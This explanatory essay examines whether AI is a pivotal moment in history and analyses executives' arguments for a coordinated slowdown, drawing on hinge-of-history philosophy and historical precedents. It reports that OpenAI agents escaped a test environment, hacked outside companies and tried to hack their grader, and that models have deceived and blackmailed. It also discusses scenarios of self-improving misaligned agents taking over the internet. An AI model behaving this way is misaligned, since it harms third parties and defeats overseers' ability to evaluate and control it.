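# Whether AI is a pivotal moment for humanity, and how industry leaders argue for urgent coordination

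## Who is calling this a decisive moment

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a Nobel laureate who then ran Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, opened his essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* with the sentence "This is a pivotal moment in human history." He predicted that machines would probably match the full range of human mental abilities within a few years. Other heads of leading AI companies have made similar claims, and several of them now ask for a coordinated slowdown of their own industry.

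Whether Hassabis is right depends on how close such machines are and on whether anything people do in the next few years can change the long-term outcome. The effect of his saying so is a separate question. He works for a company that sells AI, and talk of a turning point in history reaches investors, customers and legislators as well as the general public. Neither the money a warning brings in nor the sincerity of the executive who gives it shows whether the warning is correct.

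### What the terms mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and by extension the companies that build them. These models write software, answer questions and carry out tasks on a computer, whereas older AI programs mostly did one job each. OpenAI's GPT-4 was at the frontier in March 2023 but would look weak beside anything the leading companies sell now. Hassabis would have a standards body define the frontier by setting threshold scores on a collection of tests and raising them as models improve.

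Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do all the cognitive work a human brain can do. Hassabis uses roughly this definition, under which a system that outclassed every mathematician but could not learn an unfamiliar office job would not qualify. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* uses "superintelligence" to mean AI that far outperforms every human at nearly every mental task.

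Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing and building more capable successors. Making a new model involves writing code, devising experiments, running the training and checking the results, and AI systems already do a good deal of this work. The process could accelerate because each generation might build the next one faster than people could, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Self-improvement is "full" when no human takes part, but the companies have so far described only partial self-improvement. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code. Researchers worry most about combining this process with misalignment, in which a system's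 goals or behaviour depart from what its developers intended. Such a fault may stay hidden until the system has more freedom to act.

Some people who want AI to slow down favor a pause, which stops the training of new models for a time. Others favor pacing, which lets development continue but limits how fast capabilities improve, so that safety work can keep up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this distinction in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he wrote that pacing does not mean halting model training. If no company is willing to go first, either approach calls for coordination, in which several developers or states adopt the same limits on the understanding that the others will too.

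### The speakers and their businesses

Seven executives have done much of the public talking, and they disagree. According to a September 2026 Reuters round-up in TimesLIVE, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX asked for a coordinated slowdown. Hassabis thought Amodei's essay was broadly right in its direction but that the details needed work. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta preferred to leave safety to market incentives, Jensen Huang of Nvidia saw no need for new regulation, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft was mainly worried about a different issue.

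How a slowdown would affect each company depends partly on the form it takes. A proportional slowdown would preserve the leader's lead, while a cap on model capability would constrain the leader first and let the others catch up.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, a critic who has long analysed technology executives' manifestos, judged that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei made his appeal. Karpf cited its planned share offering, its two consecutive profitable quarters and its claim of a $30 trillion market for its products. The offering, on 19 November, raised $81.3 billion and was the largest in history, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). A company in that position has a great deal to lose by slowing alone, but less if its rivals slow too. Amodei wrote that a coordinated strategy would buy time "without sacrificing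 commercial advantage".

Altman's company, OpenAI, makes ChatGPT, whose release in November 2022 set off the present AI boom, and sells its models to businesses and software developers. OpenAI says that in September 2026 it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work, at a "real competitive cost". According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), it adds that it makes such decisions without knowing whether rivals keep to comparable standards. Common rules would put the same burden on those rivals. Altman proposes a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed people, which suits a company chasing the leader, while Amodei has talked more about limits on speed, which suit the leader. These positions match the companies' interests only loosely, though, because Amodei would also let the US government halt any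 model too powerful to contain easily, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*, and that power would probably affect the leader first.

Accounts of Hassabis's job differ because it changed a few weeks after the essay, which he signed as chief executive of Google DeepMind. On 5 August 2026, Google announced that he would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of the parent company, Alphabet, while still leading Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the laboratory as senior vice president, and nobody took the title of chief executive. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported the change alongside model delays and several prominent departures. *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Google's own account by Hassabis and Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, is more positive. In it, Hassabis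 again told staff that they had reached "a pivotal moment in human history", and added, "As a business we are in an incredibly strong position." Pichai told them, "We have to accelerate all this work."

Alphabet sells advertising, cloud computing and access to its Gemini models, and its Gemini app has more than 950 million monthly users. It earns money from the AI race even when another company leads, because it also supplies chips to a competitor. Anthropic announced in autumn 2025 that it would expand its use of Google's AI chips to a million, a deal that the Center for AI Safety valued in its newsletter at tens of billions of dollars. Alphabet's own progress had been slower than observers expected, and a more powerful Gemini model due in June 2026 had still not appeared in early August, according to ETV Bharat's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's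 Chief Scientist* (2026). Limits on the leading companies therefore have some appeal for Alphabet.

SpaceX now owns xAI, Musk's AI company, which makes the chatbot Grok. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. A company that did this would delay some revenue but keep its place in the research race.

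Meta depends on advertising revenue and has released powerful models for anyone to download. In January 2025 Zuckerberg argued that spreading advanced AI widely was safest because it would keep any single company or government from controlling it. *The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders* (Pillay, 2025) presents this view alongside those of the other executives. Mandatory approval before release would be hard to reconcile with this approach, since a company cannot take back a model that others have downloaded. By September 2026 Zuckerberg held that competition and legal liability already gave each company enough reason to train its models safely.

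Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has the clearest financial reason to oppose a slowdown. Nvidia sells the chips that most developers use to train their models, so slower training would probably mean fewer orders. Amodei also backs three bills to tighten export restrictions on American technology, one of which would require closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad.

Suleyman founded DeepMind with Hassabis and now runs Microsoft's AI division. Microsoft was OpenAI's biggest investor in 2023, so it has had a stake in a rival's models as well as its own. Suleyman says he shares Anthropic's concern with managing AI safely, but he objects to Anthropic training Claude on ideas about consciousness and welfare, which he thinks could make a very capable system impossible to control.

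All these companies depend to some degree on investors' belief in AI. In July 2026, Axios put the share of the American stock market tied to AI at roughly 40%. Anthropic's shares rose by more than 10% on 30 November, the day Amodei, its chief executive, disclosed that the company had put off training its next model. The shares were recovering from a slide the week before, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay.

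### From naming a danger to asking for a brake

The main public statements run as follows.

- 22 March 2023: In the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from a nonprofit that campaigns on technological risk, signers called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter drew 31,810 signatures. Musk backed it.
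- 30 May 2023: Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that Meta's leaders did not sign.
- 22 October 2025: The Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely, and strong public support. Prince Harry and Steve Bannon both signed, as Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) reported, and the count later passed 71,000.
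- January 2026: Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, wrote that humanity was entering a "rite of passage" that would test it as a species.
- June 2026: On the 4th, Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. The same month Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, argued for government power to intervene when companies deploy dangerous systems.
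- 21 July 2026: OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, among them Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Executives cited the incident repeatedly in the months that followed.
- 28 July 2026: More than 1,200 employees of frontier companies, Amodei included, published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), in which they asked the US government to support work on the tools that a slowdown would need. The number of signers later reached 1,386.
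- 12 September 2026: Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, by the count of Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.
- 30 November 2026: Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on superintelligence relative to people in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

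In 2023, the heads of the three leading AI laboratories signed the statement on extinction risk but not the letter calling for a pause. TIME noted that May that the statement, unlike the pause letter, had been signed by the most powerful AI company leaders. But the statement contained no proposal. The Center for AI Safety later explained that its organisers wanted to establish a consensus about the risk, whereas the pause letter, which Silicon Valley ignored, sought a particular policy on a fixed timetable.

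OpenAI had already accepted part of the principle. The letter's signers quoted an OpenAI statement that it might be important "at some point" for the most advanced projects to limit the growth of the computing power they use, and replied that the point had arrived. The disagreement was at least partly about timing. Amodei still holds that a pause made "little sense" in 2023, because the models of the day were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. By that account, the request came later because the models had changed. Critics suspect that the companies' interests also played a part.

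The warnings did not grow steadily in between. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Pichai said, "The biggest risk could be missing out." Later that year, Amodei said that building AI too fast could make humanity lose control, while building it too slowly could let authoritarian countries win. Pillay found that even people who took the extinction risk seriously widely believed any American slowdown would help China pull ahead.

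The requests grew stronger over a few months of 2026. Those who signed the July statement wanted the option of slowing down but, as Nolan noted, did not ask any company to slow down yet. Altman told reporters the next day that he and White House officials had discussed the "need" to pace AI, and that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording. In September Amodei called for an actual slowdown. By the end of November he wanted Congress to write it into law, and Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, by at least six weeks.

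Meta's leadership and its scientists now disagree. Its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the July statement less than two months before Zuckerberg said that each company could look after safety by itself.

Even the executives who want to slow AI development have not been persuaded by the earlier petitions. Amodei wrote on 30 November that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", which rules out the six-month pause proposed in 2023 and the prohibition proposed in 2025. Musk, who supported the 2023 pause, now expects research to continue at much the same speed.

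## What would make a period pivotal

When Hassabis calls this "a pivotal moment in human history", he could mean that enormous changes are under way, or that people's choices over the next few years will decide how those changes turn out. Enormous changes make a period momentous, whether or not anyone could steer them. A period is pivotal if deliberate choices made during it can change the long-run outcome more than choices at other times can.

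Upheaval and the chance to shape the long-term future don't always occur together. A society can go through an upheaval that nobody understands well enough to direct, and a few people can make a decision that binds their descendants for centuries while daily life goes on much as before. The delegates who drafted the US Constitution in the summer of 1787 changed little for most Americans that year, but Americans still live under it.

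Momentous periods are fairly common. According to the R Street Institute, an American think tank, nearly everyone born in the West since shortly after 1400 has lived through something that some historians call a revolution. Pivotal periods must be rarer, because a period is pivotal only if choices made then matter more than choices made at most other times. Strong evidence that AI will transform the economy would therefore show that the present is momentous, but would not settle whether it is pivotal.

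### The hinge of history

*Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020) collects several passages in which the philosopher Derek Parfit made the stronger claim. In 1984 Parfit wrote that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history. In 2011 he wrote, "We live during the hinge of history." In a 2015 talk at Oxford, he argued that humans may well be the only intelligent beings in the observable universe, so a civilisation lasting billions of years could arise only if it started with us. He thought the danger would ease once people had spread to other planets.

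MacAskill believes Parfit took the idea partly from the astronomer Carl Sagan. In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), Sagan imagined civilisations on many planets discovering science and soon building devices that could destroy them. Some limit what anyone may do and pass safely through what he called the "time of perils", while others perish.

*The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) puts dates and numbers on Sagan's idea. Ord's dangerous period begins with the first atomic explosion in 1945, when threats from human activity first exceeded threats from nature. Ord estimates the risk of an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a ruin from which humanity could never recover, at about one in a hundred for the twentieth century and one in six for the twenty-first. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, humanity would have about a 16% chance of lasting another thousand years. Ord therefore expects the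 period to end within a few centuries, either because people reduce the risk or because they destroy themselves.

Parfit and Ord wrote about centuries. An executive who says the next few years are decisive is making a much narrower claim, and these arguments don't establish it. Someone could agree with all of Ord's estimates and still think the 2060s will matter more than the 2020s.

Great danger alone doesn't make a period pivotal either. MacAskill points out that if nobody could reduce the risk, the time of perils would be of historical interest but wouldn't help anyone decide what to do. If the risk were higher in a later period, that period might matter more.

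MacAskill therefore replaced the vague word "important" with a technical term, "influentialness", which is how much good a person can expect to do by directly spending a unit of resources at a given time. Direct spending excludes investment, by which he means saving the money or recruiting more altruists who will act later. An earlier version of the essay, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), defined one time as more influential than another if you would rather give extra money to an altruist living then, provided that the altruist cares greatly about the far future and must spend the money on direct work.

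On this definition, influence depends on what people can do, whether or not they do it. Someone who knew in 1910 what Hitler would become, and could have talked him out of politics, would have been highly influential even if they had kept quiet. Influence also depends on what people know. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who could have shaped the whole human future but had no way of knowing it. He calls that person's time "pivotal" but not influential. This use of "pivotal" is looser than the one that matters for policy, because people can't deliberately make a choice they don't know they have.

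Influence also varies between people alive at the same time. MacAskill notes that a farmer in the Central African Republic may have no access to the opportunities that make a period special, so the period isn't influential for that farmer. By the same reasoning, the present could be pivotal for a few hundred executives, engineers and officials but ordinary for everyone else.

MacAskill argues that our own time is probably not the hinge. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replies that MacAskill's definitions describe a different claim from Parfit's. MacAskill's version assumes that an astronomical number of people will live after us, so anyone who knew it to be true would know that humanity survives and would have no reason to hurry to prevent extinction. For Parfit, the hinge was the time when survival was most in doubt and preventing extinction was most urgent.

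Mogensen also found it hard to separate spending from investment. Recruiting altruists counts as investment, but changing a society's values, for example through a religious institution, apparently counts as direct spending. AI would raise a similar difficulty, because paying to train safety researchers is both action now and preparation for later. The distinction matters for MacAskill's main practical question, which is whether to act now or save for later. It matters less for judging whether a period is pivotal, which requires comparing what the same effort could achieve at two dates.

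### Four ideas that people confuse with it

One is the singularity, which *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) describes as a break after which familiar laws, trends and tools of governance could quickly become obsolete. If governments' tools stopped working, people might have very little ability to steer the singularity once it began, and the pivotal period would be the years before it.

Political scientists have a concept closer to that of a pivotal period, the critical juncture. *The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) defines it as a fairly short period in which economic, cultural and organisational forces constrain politics less than usual. Powerful people then have more options, and their decisions can have much larger consequences and are difficult to reverse. A critical juncture differs from a pivotal period for humanity mostly in scale. Scholars have applied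 the concept to welfare systems, labour unions and banking regulation, and a decision can be critical for a country's trade unions without affecting humanity's long-run future.

Research on critical junctures also gives reason for caution in identifying pivotal periods. Capoccia and Kelemen criticize studies of whole countries for often explaining a juncture's outcome by conditions that existed beforehand. If those conditions fixed the result, the leaders of the day had no real choice to make. Capoccia and Kelemen recommend asking what else the decision-makers could plausibly have done, and what would have followed. A juncture can be real even if it produces no change, and Capoccia (2016), in *Critical junctures*, includes near misses, in which an institution almost changed.

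A point of no return is the moment after which no effort can prevent some outcome, and people may pass it without noticing. A pivotal period often comes before one, but it doesn't have to. If later generations could still correct a mistake with a hundred times the effort, the earlier period would be pivotal even without a point of no return.

Finally, some writers on AI alignment, the work of preventing misalignment, use the term "pivotal act" for one action that would make a large positive difference to the very distant future, such as permanently preventing anyone from building a dangerous superintelligence. They keep the term narrow so that researchers won't stretch it to cover work that is merely useful. *Pivotal acts means something specific* includes the objection that the term draws an artificial line between decisive actions and all others, and so encourages people to look for heroic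 ones. A period can be pivotal without any heroic action, since its outcome could depend on thousands of modest decisions by legislators, engineers and voters.

### Lock-in and leverage

Lock-in is a state of affairs that later people would find very hard to undo. The most far-reaching version in the AI literature comes from Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, early and influential writers on the dangers of superintelligence. In MacAskill's summary of their view, the first superintelligent system might become so powerful that its goals would determine how all the resources within reach are used for as long as civilisation lasts. The people who shaped those goals, well or badly, would have made the most consequential choice in history.

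In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel (2018) was more doubtful. Some religious choices have persisted for thousands of years, and the US Constitution and the outcome of the Second World War have had lasting effects. But he found few other cases that had lasted even for centuries, and fewer still in which people could have predicted which outcome would be good. He thought irreversible decisions about AI were unlikely soon, even if progress was rapid. He said this four years before ChatGPT, but his historical point doesn't depend on the state of the technology.

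Lock-in matters because a change that others soon reverse does little for the long run. Leverage is how much a given effort at a given time changes the long-run outcome, compared with the same effort at another time. To estimate it, one can work out a product for each date:

long-run effect = change in the chance of a good outcome × share of that change that lasts × value at stake

The value at stake is how much better the good outcome would be than the bad one. The change in the chance is the difference between the chance of the good outcome with the effort and without it, so an effort that only brings about what would have happened anyway scores zero.

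Suppose a foundation can pay for one campaign to make a new technology safer. If it acts now, while the subject is in the news and the rules are unwritten, it raises the chance of a good outcome by 1 percentage point. But the technology is changing quickly, so later events undo nine tenths of the improvement. If it waits twenty years, many other groups will be at work, so the same campaign will add only 0.2 points. But institutions will have settled by then, so eight tenths of the improvement will last.

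| | Change in the chance | Share that lasts | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Act in twenty years | 0.002 | 0.8 | 0.0016 |

With the same value at stake, waiting does 60% more good, although acting now has five times the immediate effect and would look far more dramatic. The result is sensitive to the least certain number, the share of the early improvement that lasts. If that share were 16% instead of 10%, acting now would do as much good as waiting.

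MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022) make a similar calculation in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*. They multiply the average value a state of affairs adds per unit of time by how long it lasts and by the share of that duration due to the event in question. In their example, a state of affairs is worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 units in four successive periods. It would have existed in the second and third periods anyway, and the event adds the first and fourth, so the event gets credit for 9 of the 15 units. They use "leverage" differently, to mean how much easier the next bit of progress on a problem is than the average bit.

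Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, found that, under a range of assumptions, high estimates of risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it, though people often assume the opposite. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, humanity could expect about five more centuries, compared with ninety-nine at one in a hundred. At the higher risk, preventing a catastrophe this century would save much less, because another would probably follow soon. The case for acting now is strongest if the danger is both high and temporary.

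The other problem is that multiplying by trillions of future lives can make even a guess at a tiny change in a tiny probability seem to outweigh any present harm. Peter Singer warned in Project Syndicate's *The Hinge of History* that seeing current problems through the lens of extinction can shrink them to almost nothing, while justifying almost anything that improves our odds of survival.

### Three turning points

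The Industrial Revolution, with which Hassabis compares AI, was as momentous as any period on record. It began in Britain in the late eighteenth century and brought the first wave of technology to transform the economic system, according to the IMF (2025). Ord reports that 95% of people lived on less than the equivalent of two dollars a day before it, compared with about 10% now. Life expectancy had stayed between 20 and 30 years since the start of farming and has since more than doubled.

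It is much harder to say who could have steered the Industrial Revolution. Garfinkel asks what an Englishman in 1780 could have done to make industry go well, with foreseeable effects on the world today, and finds no clear answer. Such a person could not have known that burning coal would threaten the climate. Reformers did change how factory owners treated workers. Britain's Factory Act of 1833, for instance, barred textile mills from employing most children under nine. That mattered a great deal to those children, but it gave reformers little control over where industrial society would end up. So the period was momentous but, as far as anyone can tell, not especially pivotal.

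In 1945 and 1946 people did recognise an opening. Several of the scientists who built the atomic bomb expected other countries to follow within years, and they warned of an arms race. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch, representing the United States, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or control every dangerous stage of atomic work, starting with uranium mining. No country could use a veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. Once the controls were working, the United States would give up its bombs. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up the veto. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan at the end of December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

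The stakes were enormous, and a working authority might have lasted. It is less certain how much anyone could have changed the chance of success. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and Baruch's terms would have left only the Americans armed, at least for a while. If Stalin would have refused any terms, the opportunity was smaller than it looked. Whatever opportunity there was ended when the Soviets tested a bomb in 1949, because an agreement to abolish the bomb then had to disarm two countries instead of one.

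People recognize some turning points only afterwards. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, an American warship dropped small depth charges as warning shots near the Soviet submarine B-59. The crew had lost radio contact and didn't know whether war had begun. As Ord recounts, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the men to prepare a nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and the political officer agreed. On any of the three other submarines in the group, their agreement would have been enough to fire it. But B-59 happened to be carrying the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused and persuaded Savitsky to surface.

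Kennedy and Khrushchev knew the week was dangerous. Kennedy later put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. But neither leader knew about the argument on the submarine, and the Americans didn't know that the Soviets had more than 90 tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba to use against an invasion. Arkhipov had extraordinary leverage for a few minutes, but nobody on shore could have tried to influence his decision, and the public learned of his role only decades later. People at the time can therefore miss the most important choice even when they are right that the period is critical.

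### What urgency adds

The fact that a period is pivotal is not by itself a reason to act this year. If Parfit was right, the pivotal period lasts for centuries, and people could spend its first decades learning. Anyone who calls for urgent action is also claiming that people who wait will lose the chance to act.

MacAskill cites an early example, from ancient China, of people overrating the importance of their own time. In the third century BC, the statesman Li Si urged the king of Qin to conquer the rival states at once, calling it "the one moment in 10,000 ages". He warned that if the king delayed, the other rulers would recover and unite against Qin, and no later king could defeat them. This is also a complete argument for urgency, because Li Si identified the opportunity, explained what would end it and said why it would not return. The king took the advice and unified China in 221 BC.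 His dynasty fell about fifteen years later, but the idea of a single Chinese empire lasted for two thousand years, so even with hindsight it is hard to say how far Li Si was wrong.

In the example above, waiting was worth 0.0016 and acting now 0.001, assuming the foundation would still be able to act in twenty years. Any chance that it won't be able to reduces the value of waiting proportionally, so acting now is better if that chance exceeds 37.5%. The threshold is higher if the foundation earns a return on its money while it waits. At the 5% annual return that MacAskill uses for illustration, it would have about 2.65 times as much money after twenty years. If its effect grew in line with its budget, the chance of losing the option would have to exceed about 76% for acting now to be better.

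Governments lose some options sooner than others. To block a downloadable model, a government has to act before the release, but if it fails to pass an AI law this year, it can usually try again next year, perhaps against stronger opposition.

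## The leaders' argument, premise by premise

The AI executives who want a coordinated slowdown argue for urgency much as Li Si did to the king of Qin. Their essays, posts and interviews contain five premises, though none of the executives sets out the argument step by step.

1. AGI, or the automation of AI research, is a few years away. AGI "is probably only a few short years away", Hassabis wrote in July 2026.
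2. Its effects will exceed those of ordinary technologies. Hassabis expects "perhaps 10x of the Industrial Revolution at 10x the speed".
3. What people do before it arrives will shape what follows. In Hassabis's words, "What we collectively do now will determine how the next phase of civilisation unfolds."
4. Capabilities are outrunning people's ability to understand and control them. Amodei warned in September that AI's growing role in building AI "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems".
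5. No company or country can slow down alone without handing the lead to a rival. This is the race premise. OpenAI wants shared standards that do not put "those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage", according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*.

They conclude that companies and governments should act together, and start now.

### What the conclusion needs

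Even an inexact forecast that AGI is near makes the conclusion urgent, because governments need time to prepare. Amodei wrote in June that Congress can take several years to act. If a workable law takes three years, legislators must start at once for AGI that is three years away, but can wait two years for AGI that is five years away.

People can also want coordination without expecting AGI soon. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) called it conceivable that AI would outperform experts in most fields within ten years. It still suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how much AI capability grows each year.

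The comparison with the Industrial Revolution mostly raises the stakes. Slowing down is justified if the harm it prevents outweighs its drawbacks, and that could be true even if AI's effects were much smaller than the Industrial Revolution's. Amodei fears that misaligned AI agents could soon do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A credible threat of that size would justify a good deal of coordination even if AI never changed the economy more than the internet has. Larger effects also make delay more harmful, since Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

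The argument fails without the claim that early choices shape the outcome, because people would then have no reason to act before AGI arrives.

The case for slowing down, specifically, depends on the claim that control is falling behind. If safety research were keeping up, companies and governments could still cooperate on sharing AI's benefits or catching criminals who use it, but they could do so without slowing AI development.

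If the race premise is right, a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, so the action has to be coordinated. But the race also makes coordination difficult, because each party gains by breaking an agreement that the others keep. Some people therefore use the premise to argue against slowing down. President Trump, for example, wrote that China would benefit from doubts about AI development, according to TimesLIVE.

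So the argument also needs the premise that enough rivals would accept a common limit and keep to it. The executives say less about this than about the danger. There is a small domestic precedent in the US, where the government blocked the release of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI on national security grounds earlier in 2026. Both companies complied until it reversed the orders, according to Inquirer's *AI leaders call for industry slowdown after security scare*. A government can hold back two rivals at once, at least for a while, but it has no such power over developers abroad.

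### Hassabis and the "precious window"

Hassabis had already made many of the points in his July essay in a conversation at Stanford, which McDowell (2026) published in June. He said that AI was arriving in "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history, worried about a race to the bottom among the leading laboratories, and asked for regulation quick enough to keep up. He also compared AI with the Industrial Revolution.

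Taken literally, ten times the change in a tenth of the time is a hundred times as much change per year. But Hassabis doesn't say whether he is counting income, inventions, lives saved or something else, and the word "perhaps" suggests that the figure is a guess. His other comparison, with the discovery of electricity or fire, is no more precise. He uses both to say that AI belongs in a different class from the internet or the mobile phone.

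These comparisons support the claim that the period will be momentous, but Hassabis says less about why it is pivotal. He writes that the future "is not yet written" and that people must use "this precious window before AGI arrives", but he doesn't explain why the window would close then. He defines AGI as matching the abilities of a human brain, and a society that had just built such a system might still be able to regulate it. The missing step is probably recursive self-improvement, since Hassabis says developers will need strong safeguards to keep control of systems that improve themselves. If AGI quickly built something much more capable, people would have little time to add those safeguards.

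Hassabis bases his case for caution more on ignorance than on a forecast of disaster. He writes that nobody knows what will happen and even the experts disagree, so with stakes this high the sensible course is "cautious optimism". That is a good reason to take easy precautions but a weaker reason to take any particular demanding one, because people who don't know what will go wrong don't know which precaution will help either. Hassabis allows for this by proposing tests of frontier models that experts would revise about every three months.

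He is also confident that researchers can solve the technical problems, "but only if we give ourselves the time and space". He accepts the premise that companies and countries are locked in a race, and thinks this is why the field isn't doing that. He treats the shortage of time as something people have created and could change.

In July, Hassabis called for "urgent action", but his proposal was milder than his language. The standards body he proposed would begin with voluntary tests before each release. It could coordinate a slowdown later "if deemed necessary", so he left open whether to slow down.

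### Amodei, from January to November

Amodei came to support a slowdown over four essays in 2026. He published the first, *The Adolescence of Technology*, in January. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described it as warning of an imminent "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilisation-level damage unless people intervened quickly and intelligently.

The essay is about "powerful AI", which Amodei defines as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone on a task for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He compares it to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He then imagines that 50 million such geniuses appear somewhere in the world around 2027, and asks what a national security adviser ought to fear. The adviser would worry about what the geniuses themselves wanted, about terrorists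 or a would-be dictator using them, and about mass unemployment and the side effects of very rapid change.

Extra time helps with some of these dangers more than others. It lets researchers look for faults in a model, but it does nothing by itself to stop a dictator from using a model that works perfectly.

Amodei thinks the risk of AI turning on people is real but not inevitable. He argues that training produces many strange behaviours nobody intended, that some of these will be persistent, focused and destructive, and that the damage they do will grow with the model's abilities. This assumes less than the claim that training will inevitably make capable models seek power. He says people who make that claim mistake a vague argument about incentives for proof. He also rejects the opposite view, that a model trained to follow instructions could never turn on anyone, because developers have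 already seen models deceive and blackmail. He concludes that humanity's odds are good if it acts carefully.

In January he still thought stopping or even substantially slowing the technology was "fundamentally untenable". If one company held back, others would build the same thing nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would carry on. He saw room only for a "slight moderation", in which democracies could deny their rivals advanced chips for a few years and use some of the resulting lead to build more carefully. He favoured limited rules for AI companies and said anything much stronger would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger".

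By June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei thought the evidence had arrived. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had shown that hacking by frontier models could threaten banks, critical infrastructure and national security. He had mainly supported transparency laws, which make companies disclose their safety procedures and test results. He now wanted mandatory outside testing and a government with the power to block the release of dangerous models, as it can ground unsafe aircraft. He added that the most powerful systems might one day need stricter controls, like those on material for nuclear weapons.

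He explained the timing by citing the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. He had preferred to wait because laws written in 2023 might have missed the most important risks. But he thought AI was now moving so fast that policy was already at least a year behind.

Amodei also wrote of a "window of opportunity" in June, but unlike Hassabis, he meant a political one. Legislators had become unusually willing to act because they had seen evidence of the risks, early economic effects and a public backlash. That willingness could fade long before AGI arrives. In January he had described this happening once already, when worry about AI risk peaked in 2023 and 2024 and then gave way to enthusiasm for AI's opportunities. The window reopened after that and could presumably reopen again, so it is a weaker reason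 for haste than a deadline that comes only once.

His forecast changed less than his policy. In January he wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one or two years away, and in June that another year or two of the same progress would probably produce it. The range was no shorter after five months, though he had become more confident. He also made the race premise more vivid, writing that a country three years behind in powerful AI might be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Anyone who believes that will reject a slowdown that gives up the lead.

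In September Amodei asked for one anyway, within limits, and gave two reasons for the change. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Similar but less severe incidents had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

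The break-in did little damage, so Amodei's argument depends on extrapolation. He imagines a group of agents just as misaligned but more capable, and warns that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. As in his January argument, the fault stays roughly constant while the abilities grow. The argument fails if developers fix such faults faster than models improve. Amodei wants to slow the growth of capabilities because he doubts developers can do this at the present speed.

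He addressed the race premise by separating the race between companies from the race between countries. Companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits, with government help where the law makes that difficult. The United States would protect its lead over China by restricting chip exports and guarding against the theft of models, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains. Democracies could then slow down by about as much as they were ahead. This expanded the January plan from a "slight moderation" to a possible year or two of extra time. He also proposed that governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian countries, though he was unsure how far that was possible.

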